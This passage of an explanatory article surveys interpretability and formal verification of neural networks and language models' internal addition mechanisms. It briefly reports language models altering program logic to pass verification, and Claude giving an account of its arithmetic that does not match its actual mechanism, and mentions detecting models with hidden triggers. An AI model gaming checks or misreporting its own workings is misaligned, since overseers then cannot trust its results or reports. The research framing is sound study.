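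| Assignment of meaning | Seeing that the outgoing carry is worth 2 | Mostly people |
| Proof | Stating the invariant and proving it | People or language models write it, and software checks it |

A current language model would probably recognise this adder, because it is in every textbook on digital circuits. Recognising it would be a much weaker test than explaining an unfamiliar algorithm from a trained network. Wesselink and colleagues verified only algorithms from publications that explained their purpose, so the models didn't have to work out what the code was for. Michaud and colleagues also knew that their network had learned addition. Someone with code from a network trained on general data would first have to decide what to prove.

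### What the Dafny proof establishes

Michaud and colleagues verified their adder with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what a program requires and what it guarantees, and adds an invariant to each loop. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Dafny then has to prove that the invariants hold when the loop starts, that each pass through the loop preserves them, and that they imply the guarantee when the loop ends. Dafny turns these claims into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver.

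The researchers translated the Python program into Dafny and wrote the annotations by hand. Their invariant for the carry doesn't mention powers of 2. It expresses the carry in terms of the previous column's bits as

$$c_i = (s_{i-1} \text{ or } t_{i-1}) \text{ and not } (y_{i-1} \text{ and } s_{i-1} \ne t_{i-1}).$$

If both input bits were 1, there must be a carry. If exactly one was 1, an output of 0 means that a carry came in, so one also goes out. A second invariant gives the rule for every output digit computed so far. The final guarantee is that the result equals Dafny's own ten-bit addition. The solver proves the remaining steps.

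A machine can therefore verify that a program is correct without giving people the best explanation of it. The column-by-column invariant is accurate, but the weighted sum shows much more clearly why the program performs addition.

Michaud and colleagues prove their theorem only for numbers of exactly ten bits, although they write that the program "correctly adds *any* binary numbers". Ten-bit addition in Dafny discards the final carry, as the program does. There are only 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers, so a laptop could have checked them all without a proof. The induction above also covers longer numbers.

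Proof-writing software also must not change the program. *DafnyPro* (2026) reports that language models sometimes change a program's logic so that it passes verification, and uses Dafny's parser to reject such changes. Wesselink and colleagues lock the program and its specification for the same reason. Preventing these changes matters even more for recovered code, since an altered program might be correct but no longer describe the network.

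### Checking programs on inputs of every length

Dafny usually needs a person or a language model to supply the invariants. A model checker automatically tries to prove a stated property or find an input that violates it. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, made model checking possible for C-RASP, the relative of RASP that works by counting.

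Jiang and colleagues translate each C-RASP program into Lustre, a language for programs that process streams of values. A count of opening brackets, for example, becomes a variable that keeps its previous value and adds 1 at each new opening bracket. They then analyze the Lustre program with a model checker called Kind2. To compare two C-RASP programs, they run both on the same stream and use Kind2 to try to prove that the outputs match at the end of every possible string. If the outputs don't always match, Kind2 can return a string on which they differ.

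In one experiment, a random search looked for a small program equivalent to a given one. Every string that Kind2 returned was added to the search as a new example. Within the 300-second limit, this produced a program with a proof of equivalence for 15 of 18 languages. A second experiment required only that the new program fit a set of examples and accept no string that the given program rejects. It succeeded for 11 languages.

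The proofs exposed mistakes that ordinary testing might have missed. When the search used only examples, it found a program for balanced brackets that was right on 99.5% of held-out strings. When it also used counterexamples from Kind2, it found one that was right on all strings.

These programs came from the search, not from trained transformers, but the same check could be useful for extracted programs expressible in C-RASP. For instance, comparing the rules that Huang and colleagues inferred from their bracket network with a correct program should automatically produce "ba" or a similar counterexample.

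### Shorter proofs from better explanations

A third approach is to prove claims directly about the network's weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

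The researchers wanted to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on (5, 9, 5, 7), (2, 9, 2, 7) and a few similar sequences, it must also be right on (5, 9, 2, 7). This is roughly because attention computes a weighted average, so a mixture of 5s and 2s can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone.

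| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check at most three different numbers at a time | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of what the head attends to | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Using details of the mechanism can also strengthen a guarantee for the same amount of computation. Some of the network's internal tables barely vary with one of their inputs, and a version of the third proof that doesn't use this fact guarantees only 34.9%.

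Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave less of the network unexplained. Proofs of the same type gave stronger guarantees for networks that fitted the simplified account more closely. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by the length of the proof and the strength of its guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

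A later application filled a gap in the account of modular addition. Zhong and colleagues had found that the MLP in a pizza network doubles an angle, but they established this by trying every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain how it does so. Each hidden unit responds most strongly to one direction on the circle, and the units' directions are spread almost evenly. Adding up their outputs approximates the area under a curve, with one rectangle per unit:

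$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos k(a+b-c).$$

The right side is highest when $c$ is the correct answer, so it is the score the network needs. Yip and colleagues only have to bound the difference between the rectangles' total area and the true area, instead of running the MLP on every pair of numbers. The time this takes grows with the number of weights, not with the number of possible inputs.

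### From the code to the network

The Dafny proof covers the adder's code but not the network it came from. The test batch the network had to pass covers at most a sixteenth of all pairs of ten-bit numbers. Running this small network on the rest would be easy. Induction on the network itself could show that it agrees with the program on numbers of any length. The proof would put a small region around each cluster and show that every point in it, combined with each pair of input bits, leads to the correct next region and output. With four regions and four pairs of bits, that takes 16 checks, plus a few for the starting state.

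Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, gave proofs of this general kind for small networks that they designed to be verifiable. The networks learned facts about families and graphs, such as whether a person has a father. For one network, they proved that the final value is always between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for a person without a father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for a person with one. The sign determines the answer, so the network must follow the rule "there is someone who is this person's father" in families of any size. They proved separately that this extracted rule is equivalent to the intended one.

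Both proofs succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on the ten main tasks and in 22 of 40 on four auxiliary ones. Tests alone would have made the results look better. For the relation "is a sister of", six of ten networks made no errors on the validation and test data, but Hara and Watanabe could prove only one of them correct. Three of the ten had confirmed counterexamples, and the checks on the other six were inconclusive.

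Proofs are harder for networks that nobody designed to be verified. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. They used their explanation of how the networks work to build an idealised version of each one, and calculated how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. Suppose the ideal network gives the right answer a score of 10 and every wrong answer at most 6. If no real score differs from the ideal one by more than 1.5, the right answer gets at least 8.5 and the wrong ones at most 7.5, so the real network must also be right.

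This guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and took about a third as long as trying every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. These failures revealed gaps in the researchers' understanding. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks departed from the explanation, for instance by leaving out some of the terms it required.

Interventions had seemed to support an earlier explanation of the same task, but that explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the interventions on a network for which the explanation couldn't be true. A strong guarantee is therefore good evidence for an explanation, but a weak one doesn't refute it, because the researchers may have turned a good explanation into a poor proof.

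The pruned versions of the programs that Huang and colleagues extracted have been tested against the network but not yet been proved to match it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) partly addresses this problem for circuits in image models by proving that a circuit agrees with the whole model throughout a continuous region of inputs.

Even a proof about the weights may not cover the software that people run. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) call this the "semantic gap", which includes differences in rounding, input preparation and chip-specific code. Hara and Watanabe's guarantees, for example, assume exact arithmetic. George and colleagues try to narrow the gap by defining, running and verifying networks within the proof assistant Lean.

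### What no verifier can do

No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. For any program Q, we can write a second program that takes a number $n$, runs Q for $n$ steps, and outputs 1 if Q has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Q never stops if and only if this second program is equivalent to one that always outputs 0. A general test for equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

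Restricting the language doesn't always help, since Yang and colleagues' proof rules out a general test for C-RASP too. The question is always decidable on a finite set of inputs, because a computer can try them all, though this may take centuries. These limits matter less in practice because they concern all programs at once and don't prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct, as with the adder.

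A more serious obstacle is that a network may have no short description. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers, but fewer than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ programs are shorter than a million bits. Almost every assignment therefore needs a program about as long as its own table. Trained networks are not random assignments, and those that generalise probably have some structure. But a network that has memorised a list of birthdays can't be reduced to a rule that generates them.

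Small irregularities can also prevent a useful proof even when the main mechanism is simple. In the networks that find the largest number, one component of the attention table is about 620 times as strong as the next. Gross and colleagues could describe the table well with that component alone, but they could not do the same for each of the matrices that produce the table. Because they didn't know how the small errors combine, they had to assume the worst case, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

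### Are prediction and control enough?

These difficulties support the view that people should try to predict and control networks rather than insist on symbolic logic or proof. A proof requires an exact statement of what the network should do, which exists for addition but not for most of what people want from a language model. Jiang and colleagues note that even robustness, a standard property in the verification of image models, still has no agreed definition for models that process sequences.

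An incomplete explanation can also be useful. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive a proof about a model from a crosscoder, a tool that represents the activity in many layers with one shared set of features. The errors are currently too large for the proof to guarantee anything about a whole model. But one of those errors measures how strongly the features affect one another. The paper uses it to find groups of related features, and early results suggest that it could help detect models with hidden triggers.

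This is enough for many purposes, and demanding a proof would only delay useful work. But someone who tested the adder only on numbers below 512 would never see it overflow. They could predict every answer correctly and might reasonably conclude that the adder always works. The invariant shows exactly which sums the adder gets wrong, without testing them.

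## How much of this works on large language models?

Michaud and colleagues recovered their adder from a network that had learned only addition. A language model learns addition along with French, Python and much else in the same layers. Huang and colleagues expect that nobody will be able to turn a whole language model into a short RASP program, but they think such models may contain short subprograms.

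Addition is a good place to look for an algorithm in a large language model, because answers are easy to check and people know several correct ones. Researchers have given three accounts of how language models add.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt contained only an arithmetic problem, such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model doesn't receive the digits separately.

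In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the network then write the answer there. Researchers found this by swapping activations between prompts. By their measure, these parts account for 96% of the model's performance on sums it gets right. About 200 neurons (hidden units) per MLP layer, or 1.5%, are enough.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Each rule is far too weak to produce an answer alone, but several together can. For 226 − 68, one rule might favour answers from 150 to 180, a second answers that end in 8, and a third answers from 130 to 160. The first leaves 31 candidates, the second reduces them to 158,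 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158, the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule by hand and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type. When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that type applied to fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Other rules presumably kept the remaining answers right. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy fell close to zero when they removed, for each sum, 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to it.

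They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorising answers and running a proper algorithm. Llama's mistakes fit that description. The sums it got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons than the sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In all three, nine quantities describe a number $a$ well: $a$ itself, and

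$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Each pair places the number $a$ on a circle, where positions repeat every $T$ numbers. Adding a term linear in $a$ turns the circles into a kind of helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the right number's activations partway through the computation. Those activations raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34. An approximation built only from the nine quantities raised it by 7.21, and a standard nine-dimensional summary of the activations raised it by 6.13.

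In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a + b$, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark say this is the "clock" method that Nanda and colleagues had proposed for small networks. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, and they only conjecture that it uses the trigonometric identities. The original account of the small networks was probably wrong about this same step, so the evidence doesn't fully support calling GPT-J's method a clock.

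*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) got much closer to this step in Llama 3.1 8B by studying questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It doesn't rotate August by six places, even though it arranges the months in a circle of twelve. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14.

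Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company where many of these researchers work, explains that each circle handles a small addition of its own. For 6 + 8, four of the circles give:

| Period | 6 | 8 | Sum on this circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The first three circles show only that the sum ends in 4. The circle with period 20 rules out 4 and 24, and the circles with periods 50 and 100 rule out 34 and the other candidates below 100. All these periods divide 100, so none of the circles can distinguish 14 from 114. Feucht and colleagues found that the model sometimes output 114 after such a transfer.

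Only 28 neurons in layer 18, or 0.2% of that layer's MLP, perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Llama's MLPs multiply two readings of the stream together, as the trigonometric identities require. In one neuron with period 5, the first reading responds to starting hours that are multiples of five, and the second to added amounts that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. On the questions about dates and times, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that responds to the starting value and another that responds to the added amount, but none do on ordinary sums.

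Feucht and colleagues could change the answer by moving the activations around the circles only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size, so other information probably contributes to the answer as well. They also didn't study how Llama gets from 14 to February.

### Rough size and last digit

The third account describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path uses rough sizes, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. Suppressing the last-digit path leaves an answer of roughly the right size, spread over about five neighbouring numbers.

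The evidence comes from replacing the model's MLPs with a stand-in whose features researchers can label, and then mapping how those features influence one another on a single prompt. The feature for "6 plus 9" also becomes active in text with no written sum, for instance when the model has to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume. When a user asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match the map.

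### Do the accounts conflict?

These papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The circle with period 10 represents a number's last digit, and the circle with period 2 represents whether the number is odd or even. A neuron that receives a wave with period 10 and passes on only the peaks will respond to sums such as 8, 18 and 28, so an observer could fairly label it "ends in 8". The neuron that Feucht and colleagues describe, which combines a multiple of five with a remainder of 1, would count as a narrow rule for Nikankin and colleagues and as one point on a circle for Kantamneni and Tegmark. Rules about ranges and rough sizes could come from the slowest waves or from the straight part of the helix.

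The accounts also differ in scope. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on addition. They found that the helix did worse than the standard summary on multiplication by 1.5, division and a simple equation, so the models probably use something else too for these tasks. They also say the clock could be one of several methods, particularly in Llama.

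Researchers still disagree about whether the pieces amount to an algorithm. Adding remainders on several circles is an algorithm if every circle gives the right remainder for every pair of numbers, but it is only a collection of rules that usually works if some neurons miss cases they should cover. None of these models is perfectly accurate, which favours the second description, though the choice of labels also matters. Nikankin and colleagues admit that they looked for patterns people would recognise, and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people count in tens.

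### Could anyone run the explanation instead of the model?

Nikankin and colleagues' rules list which neurons respond to which patterns, and the experiments remove those neurons from the model. The rules can't be run as a program because they don't specify how much each one contributes to each answer. Someone would need to add those amounts, then compare the program's answers with Llama's, including the ones Llama gets wrong.

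Kantamneni and Tegmark picked out 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and fitted a formula with linear and periodic terms to the input of each. They then ran the model with the formulas in place of the real inputs and every other neuron held at its average. It performed about 75% as well as with the real inputs. The formulas can therefore be run, but only inside GPT-J, because its own weights are still needed to turn the neurons' activity into an answer.

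The map of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features describes one sum at a time. Comparisons across 10,000 sums show the same kinds of features connecting in the same way, but neither method produces code.

For the months, a program is easy to write:

```
n = number_of(month) + offset
return months[(n - 1) % 12]
```

Here `months` is the list from January to December, and 14 gives February. The program is always right, but Llama answers 82% of these questions correctly for offsets up to twelve, so the two match on 82%, below the 90% that Huang and colleagues require. Llama's accuracy is 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours, so similar programs would pass, but so would any other correct program, whatever its method.

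The interventions show that the second line is at fault. Even when Llama got a question about months wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying the activations into an ordinary sum produced the right total in 63% of cases. Llama had often computed the total (30 in this example) but failed to convert it into the right month (June). An accurate program would keep the first line and replace the second with whatever Llama does, which nobody has worked out. Llama also can't do arithmetic modulo 12 when asked directly, so `% 12` is unlikely to be a good description of that step.

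*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) is more optimistic about the 28 neurons. It calls them a general and reliable algorithm and argues that, as long as they control the output, we can expect Llama to handle unseen additions in various forms. That condition matters because on the month problems a later step often spoils the answer, making it less reliable than the addition.

### Weights that connect the wrong things

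All three accounts started from a behaviour the researchers had chosen. A program for the whole model would have to come from the weights, and superposition makes the weights misleading. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, as arrows 120° apart. Writing a 1 along the first arrow also adds −0.5 to the reading along each of the other two. The weights therefore appear to connect the first feature to the others, although the connection didn't help reduce the training loss.

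In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, labelled features and outputs, much as Huang and colleagues expand a network into tables. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model can still complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with an "E". Each of its three paths gives some other token the highest score ("Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"), but all three give "E" a fairly high score.

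The obvious remedy is to delete the connections that do nothing. Turner and colleagues measured how much each connection changes the model's predictions and removed those with the least effect first. Removing 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the rewriting had expanded the network to about 331 million connections, so the remaining 15% is still about 50 million, roughly 17 times the original number of parameters. Reducing the connections to about that original number badly damaged the model.

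Huang and colleagues got down to three lines, but their network only had to find the most common letter. This language model is tiny, so the contrast suggests that the difficulty comes more from what a network has learned than from its size. Turner and colleagues are more hopeful. They suspect that tokens and features are the wrong units, and that the same model might need far fewer connections if its tokens were grouped, for example, by language or part of speech.

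### Normalisation and narrow prompts

Turner and colleagues' model has no normalisation, so the rewriting is exact except for the stand-in for the MLP. Ordinary language models do have normalisation, which Huang and colleagues' method needs to replace with a constant. Such a constant looks much harder to find for a language model such as Granite, whose rescaling factor varies widely, than for Huang and colleagues' small networks.

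A circuit may also be specific to the prompts used to find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that the GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences with the right name can fail on harmless variations of the input, and that circuits found for single prompts fall into families. Many studies score a circuit with every outgoing connection of its selected components, even those the search rejected. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' own experiments, this made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the selected connections.

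Llama's addition neurons generalize better, since they also mattered for questions worded differently from the ones Feucht and colleagues used to find the neurons.

### Training with almost no connections

If dense weights are the problem, one answer is to train models without them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

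Some of the circuits really are short programs. To close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, one model does roughly this:

```
is_quote = 1 at an opening quotation mark, else 0
kind     = +1 for a double mark, -1 for a single mark
closing  = kind, copied from where is_quote is 1
```

Two MLP neurons compute the first two variables, and one attention head does the copying. The circuit has nine connections, and Gao and colleagues could account for all of them.

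Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head averages an "opening bracket" signal over the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Reading this as a program reveals a bug, because two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20. The circuit should therefore treat a long nested list like a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested this, and the model did leave out the second bracket on long lists. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The small bracket networks that Huang and colleagues decompiled avoid it by comparing the brackets' share with the start token's share, which shrinks at the same rate as the input gets longer.

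This is the best case so far for extracting code from a network trained on realistic text, because the explanation predicted a failure that nobody had been looking for. But each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day, even though they had chosen those three because they looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

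Independent studies of weight-sparse transformers have had mixed results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many weights in these models can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense model Pythia-70M. But a replication by Drori, reported by Turner and colleagues, found that the small, tidy circuits can misrepresent what the sparse model does.

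Gao and colleagues studied an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Both tests show that the two models share a variable, but they don't establish that the models share a program.

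### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate each weight matrix $W$ by a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

$$W \approx AB.$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form one unit, which reads a few dimensions of the input and writes to a few dimensions of the output. Researchers can switch units off one at a time, as they do with neurons. On single matrices from GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, the method found circuits with fewer connections than competing methods did and needed less than 1% of the data they use.

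Replacing a whole model is harder because the errors accumulate. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, the loss on new text was 3.90. Training the surviving weights further lowered it to 3.44, about the same as for a model trained to be sparse from the start. After this training, the network differs slightly from the one they set out to explain. The new network also keeps the normalisation and has 26.8 million active weights.

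The units are easier to work with than raw weights, but they still need interpreting. Yan and colleagues closely examined six units from a circuit that compares numbers. Four seemed to respond to numbers or quantities, one to syntax and one to names. A list of such units identifies which parts matter for a task, but somebody would still have to turn it into steps.

### Short programs inside a long one

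The best candidate for a short subprogram in a pretrained model is the induction head, the two-step copying mechanism that Huang and colleagues extracted from a small network. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that these heads are the main source of language models' ability to pick up patterns from a prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a shared copying core in most of their Pythia models, which had learned to copy from general text. This core also looks like a single subroutine. Huang and colleagues leave extracting such subprograms from language models to future work.

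Gao and colleagues see two ways forward. One is to build a series of readable models up to roughly the level of GPT-3, in the hope that large and small transformers share the same basic circuits. The other is to train a bridged sparse model only on the cases that matter most, such as deception or refusals, instead of trying to explain everything a model does. In either case, they expect AI systems to do much of the interpretation, but suspect that automation will stall until researchers can give those systems simpler units to work with. They also see a real possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

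Addition can't settle that question, because models may not follow a simple description even though one exists. The arithmetic results also come from models released by 2024, most of which store numbers below about 1,000 as single tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model such as Gemma 2 9B, which reads numbers digit by digit, must need extra steps to combine the digits. Its method could be closer to the one taught in school, and researchers might be able to find a carry in it.
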